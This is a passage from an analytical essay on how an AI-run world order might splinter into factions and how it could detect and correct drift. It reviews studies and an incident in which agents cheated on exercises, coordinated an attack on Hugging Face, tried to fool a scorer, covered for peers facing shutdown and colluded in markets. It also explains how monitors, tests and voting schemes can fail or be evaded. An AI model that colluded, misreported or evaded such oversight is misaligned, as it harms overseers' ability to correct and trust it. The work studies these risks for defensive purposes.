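*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, and all except the outdated GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift over 30 steps. But when the newer models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its original goal, and could see its record, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

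In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the instructions from profit to emissions after 15 steps. GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. In a world order run by AI systems, a security branch with a long record of alerts might likewise fail to stand down when the top of the order tells it to.

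These experiments are small, with ten runs per setting, and the handover test used a single record from GPT-4o mini. A second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room, suggested that the effect of a bad record depends heavily on the environment. This kind of drift is shallower than a change made by training because it depends on the record the system is given, so a fresh copy with an empty record would not have it. But a fresh copy that has to continue another system's work needs that system's record, and may pick up the bad habits in it.

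### Shared flaws and separate ones

Copies share any flaws in the original, but what one copy learns later, on the job or in special training, stays with that copy unless others learn from the same material. Conflict between the copies could arise mainly from these separate changes.

Suppose the research branch trains one system in simulations where an alarm always stops once the danger is over. The system learns to stop alarms, much as the CoinRun agent learned to go right, and copies of it then run all three branches. Nothing seems wrong until new equipment makes it possible to silence an alarm without removing the danger. The energy branch then raises the temperature at which its transformers give a warning, the security branch tells its patrols to file fewer reports, and the research branch starts to prefer designs that set off no alarms in testing. No branch objects to what the others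 do, because each would have done the same.

If the systems at the top are also copies, the drift is uniform and the order stays as united as before. If a human parliament is at the top, the three branches under it agree with each other but not with the parliament.

A shared flaw may not appear everywhere at the same time. Perhaps only the security branch gets the new equipment, which lets its systems silence an alarm without removing the danger, while the old alarms in the power stations still stop only when the danger does. The top level would see one bad branch and two good ones. It might conclude that police work had corrupted the security branch's systems and replace them with trusted copies from the energy branch. Because the copies have the same flaw, they would begin silencing alarms as soon as they arrived.

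In the other case, the original system is sound and the copies change as they work. The security branch learns from missed attacks, the energy branch from blackouts, and the research branch from failed projects. Copies in the same branch learn from the same records, so they stay alike, but they become less like the copies in other branches. All three branches would still say that they want the inhabitants to be safe. In a hard winter with too little electricity, the security branch wants to keep every radar running, the energy branch wants to heat homes, and the research branch wants to finish a reactor that would prevent the next shortage. The top can decide among them as long as each branch gives more weight to the top's decision than to its own view of safety. The branches also learned to defer to the top, and further learning could weaken that deference.

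How the order trains its systems can affect whether they differ from one another or all share the same faults. Suppose each of three branches has a 10 per cent chance, independently of the others, of picking up a particular bad trait in each generation. If the branches learn separately, the chance that at least one has the trait is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, but the chance that all three have it is only 0.1 per cent. Now suppose the research branch pools all their records to train the next generation, and one affected branch is enough to pass the trait to all of them. The branches will then never differ in whether they have the trait, but the chance that they all have it rises from 0.1 to 27 per cent.

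## How parts of one order could form factions

A faction is a group of parts that coordinate to pursue an interest different from the aims of the order's top level. A bad trait that spreads through all three branches makes them alike, but does not by itself make them coordinate. The copies that silenced alarms in every branch had diverged without coordinating, since each would have done the same without the others.

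Rebellion is harder for the top to handle when it is coordinated. If the top can replace 100 grid controllers a day, a thousand that rebel on scattered days over a year cause little trouble, because fewer than three need replacing on an average day. If the same thousand all rebel on one morning, 900 of them are still in place that night.

It can be hard to tell a shared flaw from a common plan. In the comments on *AGIs as collectives*, a post about groups of generally intelligent AI systems, one reader suggests testing whether two sets of computers hold one AI or several by cutting every cable between them and seeing whether both sides still pursue goals. A similar test works for factions. If the parts still misbehave in the same way once disconnected, they probably share a flaw, and if their plan fails, they were coordinating. The test can miss coordination between identical copies, which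 might predict each other well enough to act together without sending a message.

### What could set parts against the top

Exact copies whose goals refer to themselves may come into conflict, like the controllers that each want spare parts for their own station. Such controllers could also form alliances, though probably not stable ones. If three of them had to divide 12 transformers and any two could outvote the third, A and B might agree to take six each. C, who would get nothing, could then offer B seven and keep five, and A could respond by offering C six. The bargaining could go on forever, because the controller left out can always make one of the others a better offer. The top could break up an alliance like this by making an offer of its own. But all three controllers would rather transformers went to power stations than to radar sites, so they may stay allied against the security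 branch.

Rewards could create more durable factions. *AGIs as collectives* points out that it is hard to train a group on its joint result, because nobody knows how much each member contributed. A member that starts learning a useful skill may disrupt the others at first, and the drop in the joint reward then trains it to stop. To avoid this problem, an order might score each branch on its own results, such as the energy branch on blackouts and the security branch on attacks. If burying the cables were the cheapest way to prevent attacks on the grid, the energy branch would have little reason to do it, since it would pay the bill and the security branch would get most of the credit. Within a branch, meanwhile, all the systems gain from the same score and already exchange messages as part of their work. This gives them a common interest and a means of coordinating, so the branches are probably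 the most likely factions.

A division between older and newer versions would cut across the branches. When the research branch finds a mistake in a system's goal, it trains a corrected generation to replace the old one. Old systems in any branch that still care about the mistaken goal have a reason to resist, because nobody will pursue that goal after the replacement. It is unclear where the line between versions would fall. The reader who suggested cutting the cables also lists nine degrees of likeness between AI systems, from exact copies, through networks trained from a common ancestor, to systems with entirely different designs. Goals might differ at any of these degrees except the first.

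The last way factions could form requires no mistake in training. If some parts copy themselves or gain resources faster than others, they become more common. Suppose one scheduling system in a million asks for helpers more readily than the rest, so its line grows 10 per cent faster in each round of copying. After *t* rounds, the ratio of its line to all the others is 1.1^*t* / 1,000,000, so it is in the majority after about 145 rounds. Most of the systems then share a tendency to seek helpers. This gives them a common aim to coordinate around, though they would not be a faction until they did.

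### Selection inside a united whole

Cancer shows that factions can form even when all the parts depend on one whole. A cell with a mutation that makes it divide too often leaves more descendants than its neighbours, so the mutation spreads through the tissue. Selection among cells favours those that divide faster now, even though the tumour usually dies with the body.

Some genes do something similar by raising their own chance of being passed on when the body makes sperm or eggs. An ordinary gene variant has an even chance of passing from a parent to each offspring. Some male mice carry a stretch of chromosome, called the *t* haplotype, that disables sperm lacking it, and they often pass it to more than 90 per cent of their offspring. It spreads even though mice that inherit it from both parents usually die before birth or, if male, are sterile. This harms the mouse's other genes, so selection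 favours any of them that can suppress the haplotype. The biologist Egbert Leigh, in *Adaptation and Diversity* (1971), compared the genes to a parliament whose members combine against one that harms the rest. By the same reasoning, most parts of an AI-run order might help the top suppress a line that was crowding them out.

The comparison with cells breaks down over how differences arise and how copies are made. Cells differ because they sometimes copy their DNA wrongly, but digital error correction would make such errors extremely rare in software. A cell also carries its own equipment for dividing, whereas a program needs a computer that somebody assigns to it. Learned differences can still be passed on if an order makes new copies from systems that have been at work for years, because the copies inherit what those systems learned. The top of the order may even select among systems itself,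 by giving more computers to those that report the best figures.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests another reason selection might stop. If AI systems were equally good at gaining resources whatever their ultimate goals, no set of values would have much of an advantage. This seems right for systems that all try to grow, but a controller that stops requesting helpers once its grid is stable will still lose ground to one that keeps requesting them.

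In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues that a singleton could control selection. He imagines a future in which beings that devote all their resources to work and expansion outcompete those that use some of them for what makes life worth living. No group could safely hold back alone, because the others would overtake it. A singleton could restrain everyone at once, for instance by taxing the types that would otherwise take over and subsidising the rest.

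The top could apply this to its own parts by limiting how many copies each line may have. But the systems enforcing the limit are parts too, so they could weaken it. If branches could choose which licensing system to apply to, the most lenient ones would get the most work, and the order might make more copies of them. Even so, 145 rounds of copying give a top that keeps an accurate count plenty of time to respond. Selection seems the easiest of the four sources to control, as long as the top can trust whoever does the counting.

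### When the supervisor has a reason to keep quiet

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) shows why a supervisor might hide information from the principal it reports to. In its three-level model, the supervisor sits between the principal and an agent. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of how productive the agent is, which it can hide but not forge. A productive agent can reach the usual result with little effort and doesn't want the principal to know this, so it will pay the supervisor to claim that it found nothing.

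Suppose a grid controller at the bottom of such a hierarchy has spare power that is worth 10 to it as long as the top does not find out. An auditor discovers the spare power half the time. The controller would give up to 10 for the auditor's silence, so the top has to offer a reward of at least 10 for each discovery the auditor reports, or 5 per audit on average. If secret favours are awkward to deliver, so that the auditor gains only 6 when the controller gives up 10, a reward of 6 is enough. The top can also reduce what the controller gains from secrecy, so that the controller would give up less for the auditor's silence.

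Tirole finds that the principal can do as well as possible with contracts that leave the supervisor and the agent nothing to gain from colluding. These contracts have drawbacks for the principal, who has to reward the supervisor for evidence and usually give the agent weaker incentives than it would otherwise choose. Tirole assumes that the supervisor and the agent can rely on each other to keep a secret bargain, which people often manage only by dealing with each other for a long time.

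Copies with a common goal might collude without a bargain. If the auditor and the controller both want the reserves to stay full, hiding the spare power already gives the auditor what it wants. A reward will tempt it to report the spare power only if it can use the reward to keep more reserves full elsewhere. Tirole's recommended arrangement therefore works best on supervisors with interests of their own, and the loyal-parts argument was meant to avoid the need for such supervisors.

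Some experimental evidence suggests that AI supervisors will cover for other systems. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) gave language models tasks, such as scoring another AI system's work, that would lead to that system's shutdown if done honestly. Some models inflated the score or interfered with the shutdown, although nobody had asked them to protect the other system and they knew of it only from records of earlier dealings. The situations were staged, and the models may have been acting out a familiar story about comrades, but a supervisor that did the same would still be filing a false report.

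Other experiments study collusion for profit. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had language models act as sellers in a simulated market. The sellers colluded more when they could message each other. Their tendency to collude also differed between models and changed when the experimenters added oversight or had an authority press the sellers for results.

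*Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a market where competing firms each decide how much to produce, and all earn more if all produce less. With no rules, severe collusion occurred in half of the runs. Instructions prohibiting collusion did not reliably reduce it, while a system of enforced penalties cut severe collusion to 5.6 per cent of runs. As in Malenfant's game, the experimenters assigned the motive in both markets, so the results show only that language models can find and keep to a common plan once they have a common interest.

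### Seven hundred agents and a scorer

In July 2026, a group of AI agents developed a common interest that nobody had assigned them. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, and each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

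Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) trace the agents' common interest to the exercises. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of these were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents that got one of them began to look for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the answers. But they believed, wrongly, that an automatic scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any answer they had reached improperly, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

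The attack was mostly a search for information about this imagined scorer. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It labelled 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

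The agents organised themselves quickly. The one that had started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same exercise and a much larger budget. The newcomer then divided the work among others and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with the newcomer. The agents named owners for shared projects and let one another call for a hold or a veto. When one agent asked about emailing a real researcher for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. In another case, the chance to veto was a formality, because the agent that proposed the plan waited only about 40 seconds for objections. After one agent mistakenly posted under another's name, at least 19 agents published cryptographic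 keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July.

The agents also took risks for each other. Some experiments on the scorer required an agent to ruin its own exercise, so "recruiters" looked for volunteers with little budget left. One reluctant agent decided to keep its promise after being told that its own score was already spoiled and that the result could save hundreds of others. But the agent that first proposed planting devices to report on the scorer removed its own device shortly before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk to its own result too high.

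This counts somewhat against the idea that copies with self-referring goals will treat each other as rival misers would. Each agent wanted to pass its own exercise, yet Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding and only a few explicit trades. Much of the cooperation can be explained by the fact that a general method of cheating would have benefited every agent, but this does not explain why agents helped after they could no longer pass, or sent back findings they could never use. An OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have carried a useful habit into a situation where nobody wanted it. The investigators did not test this explanation.

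The agents also did not inform on each other. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few limited their involvement or stayed out of it. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. Some instead reported problems to the message board, as if it were the proper authority.

For a few days these agents fitted the definition of a faction, since they were coordinating on an interest that OpenAI did not share. That interest was passing an exercise, and it had no obvious purpose once the exercise was over. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Those that stopped included all eleven that the analysis had ranked as the attack's main coordinators, and activity then fell sharply. When Hugging Face shut out the remaining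 agents on 13 July, some of them decided to wait, and one posted a notice that it had lost access. The agents tried to deceive the scorer far more than they tried to deceive people, and they ran on OpenAI's computers throughout.

However, the evidence that the group was short-lived covers only a single week. A later set of agents rediscovered the board and began signing messages as the first set had. According to OpenAI, agents had been setting up unauthorised boards during training since May, and some went on to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July. The investigation covered none of this. Even if the agents' aims end with them, a practice they started can evidently continue among later agents.

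In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra gives her personal view that the agents were hardly trying to pursue a long-term strategy, but easily could have done so if they had cared about fooling people instead of a scorer. A lasting group would recruit newer models, try to make them serve its interests, and weaken the systems meant to detect it. She expects the leading AI agents to be capable of setting up such a hidden group inside an AI company within about six months. The incident is strong evidence for her claim that agents are ready to cooperate. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would keep a common aim from one generation to the next, as a faction in a world order would have to.

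Some of the details are also in doubt, because the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were running the same model. The readers often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, so the stories of sacrifice may be too flattering. The investigators could not rule out that the readers had misled them on purpose. They therefore faced Tirole's problem themselves, because their supervisors might sympathise with the agents they were checking.

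### Could factions merge their goals?

Even if lasting factions did form, they might not break up the order. The main reason is that the AI systems could settle their differences by merging, which means replacing their separate goals with a combined one and leaving a single system to pursue it. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) proved a theorem that suggests what form the combined goal should take. The theorem assumes that the group and all its members choose between risky options by maximising the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. If the group is also indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs.

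Take a dispute between the security branch and the energy branch over 100 units of electricity. Each branch values its share at the square root of the amount, so the first units matter most. If the security branch gets *x* units and its goal has weight *w*, the merged system maximises

*w*√*x* + (1 − *w*)√(100 − *x*).

In a fight, 40 units would be lost, and each branch would have an even chance of winning the other 60. That chance is worth ½ × √60, or about 3.9, to each.

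| Weight on the security branch (*w*) | Units for security and energy | Value to security | Value to energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50 and 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 2/3 | 80 and 20 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| 3/4 | 90 and 10 | 9.5 | 3.2 |

Both branches prefer either of the first two mergers to a fight, but the energy branch would rather fight than accept the third. Any division that gives each branch more than 15 units is better for both than fighting, but Harsanyi's theorem does not determine which of these divisions to choose.

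The branches would therefore have to bargain over the weights, and each could gain by bluffing. If the energy branch could convince the security branch that it would win four fights out of five, it could refuse anything below about 38 units. A branch could also misstate its goal. The theorem doesn't fix the scale on which each branch measures its utility, so if the security branch doubled all its numbers, "equal" weights would give it 80 units instead of 50. To merge on fair terms, each branch would have to verify what the other wanted and how well it would do in a fight. It is uncertain whether AI systems will ever read each other's goals reliably.

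The merger would also be hard to enforce. The energy branch, for example, might secretly keep a few power stations in case it came to regret the terms. The branches could try to prevent this by building the new system together, inspecting it, and handing over everything they control. That might work if they could inspect each other thoroughly enough to find anything held back. But then the top could inspect the branches the same way, provided it still had access to them, and might have found the factions before they had anything to merge.

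A merger between two branches settles their conflict with each other, but not their conflict with the top. If the top is not a party to the merger, the two factions become one larger faction, which may be better placed to take over. Merging therefore makes fragmentation less likely but could make capture more likely.

Hanson had hoped that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people's property. Dai replies in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) that AI systems able to merge would not need laws among themselves. A human parliament at the top of an order could then not count on the branches to uphold its laws out of self-interest.

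Dai's second conclusion is that a system that lets people shut it down or change how it works could seemingly not merge with one that doesn't. For example, the energy branch might accept correction by the parliament while the security branch has stopped accepting it. If the merged system accepted correction, the parliament could rewrite its goal and undo everything the security branch had bargained for. If it did not, the energy branch would have given up the correction it was built to accept. The two branches could still agree that the parliament may correct only the systems that run the power stations, but that would be a treaty rather than a merger, and somebody would have to enforce it.

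Dai raised this as a worry about competition between AI systems, and was unsure whether others agreed. Inside a singleton, the same effect partly helps the top, because a faction that refuses correction could not use a merger offer to absorb the parts that still accept correction. But it could merge with other factions that refuse. The obedient parts would then face a single opponent with a single goal, and would have to rely on the top to coordinate them.

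## How an order could detect and correct divergence

A faction is easiest to stop before it forms, while each divergent part is still acting alone. The top of the order has to notice that a part has diverged, then repair or replace it. The most detailed proposal is in *AGI and Lock-in*, where Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask whether an institution run by AI could pursue the same goal for millions of years. They assume that its AI systems are about as capable as humans and share its goal at the start. They accept that some systems may drift later, and look for ways to keep the institution pursuing its original goal even so.

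### What error correction protects

The simplest way to protect a stored goal from errors is to store several copies of every bit and use the majority value. If each of five copies of a bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping before the next check, the chance that most of them flip is about one in 100,000 trillion. Majority voting also protects calculations, if several machines carry out each step and pass on the most common result. A calculation of *w* steps then takes a number of steps proportional to *w* log *w*, which is practical even for very long calculations. Keeping copies in many places guards against fires and earthquakes.

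These methods catch accidental changes, but not changes that a program makes while working correctly. When a security system learns from a missed attack, its learning program correctly produces new settings, so error correction will preserve them just as it preserved the old ones. The top could compare the system with its saved original, but that would show only that the system had changed, not whether its values had.

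### One interpreter or many copies of the goal

Somebody therefore has to judge what the goal requires. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the goal as one or more minds because a mind, unlike a written text, can answer questions about cases the goal's writers never imagined. When a hard case comes up, such as whether emulations count as inhabitants, the order starts a fresh copy of the stored mind, tells it what it needs to know, and asks for a ruling.

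A newly started judge has had no time to drift, but whoever writes its briefing could sway it. To reduce this risk, the order could start several judges, give each a different summary with the arguments in a different order, and let some of them advise on how to brief the rest. If the judges still disagreed after discussing their verdicts, a cautious order could choose an option that was clearly not catastrophic, even if it was probably not the best, and keep its systems away from the argument that had divided the judges.

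Finnveden and colleagues also prefer parts that follow these central judges because such parts are easier to check than parts that each hold their own copy of the goal. A supervisor would need to find out whether a grid controller can predict the judges' rulings reasonably well and whether it wants to follow them. The supervisor can check the controller's predictions by asking the judges. A controller that wants to follow the judges also has a reason to ask them when it is unsure, while one with its own slightly mistaken version of the goal may go ahead without asking.

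The order could have several interpreters resolve their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling, so that one interpreter's mistake doesn't spread to every part of the order. A colony at the nearest star could not wait for their answers, so it would need its own interpreters, and the two groups might come to disagree. They could agree in advance on a procedure for resolving such disagreements and store it unchanged in both places, but this helps only if both groups still care what the procedure recommends.

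### Resets, supervisors and tests

A reset returns a system to an earlier saved state whose behaviour the order has tested. It removes any drift since then, and it makes testing easier, because a system that never runs for more than a week can't build up a long, untested history. Shulman's short-lived copies use the same idea, and both methods have the drawback that the system forgets what it has learned. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems may matter morally too. They set the issue aside, partly because it might be possible to design systems that resets don't harm, and partly because unscrupulous rulers might use resets anyway.

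Several nearly identical systems could also do the same task, so that the others could outvote any one that drifted by chance. This multiplies the computing cost and offers no protection when they all drift in the same way.

Some jobs need a long memory. An AI that has worked as an engineer on one reactor for ten years can't start afresh every week. The design therefore puts such systems under supervisors that have spent much less time on the subject and must approve every new insight or design. The supervisors may not know whether a decision is the best one, but they can often recognise a catastrophic one. They will presumably also reject some good ideas because they don't understand them.

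The order would keep testing its systems before and during all this work. It could put a copy of a system in a simulated crisis where the copy could seize power, or show it a colleague behaving suspiciously and see whether it reports the colleague. The order would start with tests that take few resources and save the more intensive ones for systems that seemed dangerous. To teach a trusted system a trade, experimenters would look for the smallest change that gave it the skill, and test the changed system before copying it. A supervisor that could read a system's internal workings might notice that the system's goals had changed without seeing the argument that changed them. That would be useful because the argument might change the supervisor's goals too.

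Tests can't cover every situation. A system might plan to rebel only when it sees the two prime factors of a certain enormous number, which it could check by multiplying them. If the testers can't find those factors, they can't stage the test. It would also be too expensive to simulate twenty years of police work for every AI officer. Finnveden and colleagues suggest closely supervising systems whenever they receive an input that testers could not have produced.

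These methods would also prevent changes of mind for the better. If fresh judges always rule by the order's first-year values, an order that began with a cruel goal stays cruel, and a singleton has no outside powers to correct it. An order could instead resist all changes except those it endorses, such as the results of votes or moral reflection. It would then have to decide whether a particular change came from reflection or from drift.

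### How much is a majority worth?

The value of redundant systems depends on how often they fail together. Suppose five copies of a judge vote on whether to disarm a patrol, and each errs with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The majority errs if at least three of them do, which has a probability of

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12 per cent. Now add a 1 per cent chance of a common-cause failure, a fault that strikes all the copies together because they share its source. It might be a flaw in the original system or a false report that every judge believes. The majority then errs with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 1.1 per cent.

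| Copies voting | Majority errs, independent errors only | Majority errs, with a 1% common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.72% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.11% |
| 11 | 0.0006% | 1.0006% |

Neither more copies nor a stricter rule can bring the figure below 1 per cent. If the patrol needed permission from all five judges to fire, independent errors would let a wrong shot through about once in 3.2 million cases, but a fault that misled all five would still let one through once in a hundred.

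Similarity among the judges is not always this harmful. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a committee grows very large, its error rate approaches the probability that circumstances make each member more likely to be wrong than right. If a shared influence makes the members less reliable but doesn't push them below even odds, the committee only needs more members. So the order can leave its judges similar in some ways, but it has to avoid situations that mislead most of them, and it may not know in advance what those are.

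Current language models often err on the same questions. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on questions such as whether a program worked or a mathematical solution was correct. They estimated the correlation between the models' errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they coincide. When they asked one model the same question repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority of three answers gained almost nothing. For open models from different families, the average was about 0.6. At that correlation, if each member errs 5 per cent of the time, the formula for their simplest mathematical model gives an error rate of about 1.7 per cent even for an infinitely large committee.

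The figure for repeated answers may be too pessimistic for the judges in Finnveden and colleagues' design, because Li and Hai's models saw the same question each time. Judges given different briefings might make less similar mistakes.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence related to another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The effective number of independent votes on a panel of *n* judges is

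*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli found an *r* of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones and puts the limit for any number of similar judges at about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member 71.8 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were right in 90.9 per cent of cases, though nine independent judges of that quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of these "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

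Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured a quantity similar to the 1 per cent in the example. All 67 models that Chen tested failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, with a margin of error from 3.0 to 8.1. A vote cannot pick a right answer that no model has given. The correlations between pairs of models predicted a rate of only about 2.3 per cent, so an order that compared its judges two at a time could badly underestimate the chance that all of them would fail together.

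Other tests found similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. Models' errors may become more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

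These are errors of knowledge and judgement, though, not changes in goals. Two models that fail on the same mathematics problem won't necessarily develop the same wrong goal. Drift that comes from each system's own experience may well be more independent than mistakes that come from similar training data. Finnveden and colleagues propose voting only as a safeguard against drift that is effectively random, and it should still work for that purpose.

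### Agreement when some members lie

Voting also requires everyone to receive the same votes. A disloyal judge could tell the energy branch that it voted yes and the security branch that it voted no, and the two branches might then act on different results. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) works out when loyal members can still agree. In its scenario, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor who sends whatever messages he likes. All loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave.

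With three members, one of them a traitor, no procedure can guarantee both that genuine orders are obeyed and that the honest members act alike. Say that a relay passes the top's orders to patrols A and B. The relay tells A to stand down, but B reports that the relay told it to stay on alert. A can't tell whether the relay or B is lying. Since the relay may be honest, A has to obey it and stand down. B has to obey the relay for the same reason, so a lying relay can make the two honest patrols do different things by sending them different orders.

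A third patrol solves the problem. Each patrol tells the others what it heard from the relay, then follows the majority of the three reports, including its own, or an order fixed in advance if there is no majority. If one patrol lies, each honest patrol still has two true reports. If the relay lies, all three patrols are honest and have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to reach agreement when *f* of them may behave in any way. Lamport and colleagues prove this by showing that a method for fewer members would also solve the three-member case, which is impossible.

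The limit disappears if members can sign their messages and nobody can forge a loyal member's signature. A relay that signed two contradictory orders would be exposed as soon as the patrols compared them. Signing is easy for AI systems, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face began doing it within days. With or without signatures, the messages still have to arrive, and members need a way to tell when one is missing. Agreement is also slow, because an order may have to pass through *f* + 1 transmissions in a row. With three traitors and members split between Earth and Mars, that could take almost an hour and a half. Without signatures, a group of ten would also need thousands of messages to agree on a single order.

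The result guarantees that loyal members act on the same command, even if the command is bad. "Loyal" means only that a member follows the procedure. Lamport and colleagues deliberately leave a "bad plan" undefined, and they point out that if a faulty source supplies a meaningless value, their method ensures only that everyone uses the same meaningless value. Judges whose goals had all drifted in the same direction could still follow the procedure perfectly. The world order would avoid fragmentation, but its aims would have changed. The result also takes *f*, the number of faulty members, as given, but in a group of copies one shared flaw could make every member faulty.

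### Who supervises the supervisors?

Supervisors can drift too, so they also need supervision. To avoid an endless chain, the design requires a supervisor only to have changed less than the system it watches, not to be wiser. A copy with one month's experience could supervise the engineer with ten years at the reactor, and a copy started this morning could supervise that one. The newest copy has had almost no time to drift, and if anyone doubts it, the order can start another. Testers can also watch each other. If a dangerous argument corrupts most of a group of testers, the few that notice can raise the alarm, and the order can reset the whole group along with the system they were testing.

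This is a good answer to drift, but the chain ends at the saved state, which nothing in the chain checks. If the original has a hidden flaw, a fresh copy has it too and probably won't recognise it in others. Three supervisors in a row that each miss one divergence in ten would let through only one in a thousand if their misses were independent. If all three missed the same 5 per cent of divergences, at least 5 per cent would get through. Supervisors may also cover for the systems below them, as some language models did in Potter and colleagues' tests.

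Pierucci and colleagues would rely less on loyalty. They argue that training alone can't guarantee good behaviour, and that an institution should also use public rules about who may act, what others can observe, which actions bring penalties, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. Obeying should then be the best choice even for a system whose goals have gone wrong. Enforced penalties did reduce collusion in their simulated market. In a world order, however, somebody would have to enforce the penalties, and if the security branch did so, the final enforcer would be the part of the order that is hardest to punish.

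### Can a system that is often reset do its work?

Frequent resets may leave a system with too little experience to be useful. To estimate this trade-off roughly, imagine a million grid controllers, each with a one in 10,000 chance of starting to drift on any given day. After a reset, a controller needs five days to learn the peculiarities of its local grid. The order spreads the resets evenly over time.

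| Time between resets | Share of time a controller knows its grid | Drifted controllers on an average day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 29% | about 350 |
| 30 days | 83% | about 1,500 |
| 365 days | 99% | about 18,000 |

The figures are invented, but any order that uses resets faces a choice like this. It could shorten the five days by giving each fresh controller its predecessor's records, but these can pass on bad habits, as in Menon and colleagues' handover test. It could also save a new starting state that includes the local knowledge, but it would then have to test that state for drift again.

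Finnveden and colleagues reply that the order can often reset systems whose work needs little background to a tested state, and supervise those that need years of it. This seems adequate for grid controllers but less convincing for the research branch, whose job is to learn what nobody knows yet. A supervisor that has avoided learning new physics can hardly tell whether a reactor based on it is safe.

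The order could give up such research. A singleton with no competitors might tolerate the resulting stagnation, and Finnveden and colleagues note that halting technological progress and other change would remove most of the need for continual learning. If the order stopped research too early, it might be unable to leave the Earth before the ageing Sun made the planet uninhabitable, though it would have around a billion years to reconsider that decision.

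### Testing systems more capable than the testers

As long as the order never improves its AI, its testers can be as capable as the systems they test. They can then spot and remove any clue that would let a system tell a test from a real situation. They should also be able to recognise when an action would harm the institution.

An order that wants better systems loses this advantage. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests a partial remedy in which each new system is only slightly stronger than its testers, and several testers with more computing time check each of its decisions. Together, the testers might be more capable than the new system. Adding testers may not be enough, since the nine judges on Kohli's panel did no better together than the best one did alone. But that panel only voted on short questions, while a team of testers could divide a decision into parts and spend much longer on each.

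Kim and colleagues found that when they used one language model to mark others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted mistakes that it would have made too. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Similarly, a weak tester could reject a sound plan from a stronger system, which is wasteful but fairly safe, or approve a dangerous plan because it would have made the same mistake.

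Independent evidence about the right answers would help, but a weak judge can replace only some of it. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting for the judge's biases can at most halve the number of answers that need checking against the truth. Testers can check arithmetic this way, but the closest they can get to the truth about loyalty is a ruling from the central judges, who may understand the new system no better than the testers do.

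A small risk in each generation can also add up to a large one. If each new generation had a 1 per cent chance of passing its tests with a flawed goal, the chance of at least one such failure in 100 generations would be about 63 per cent, and the flawed generation would then test the next one.

### How confident are the designers?

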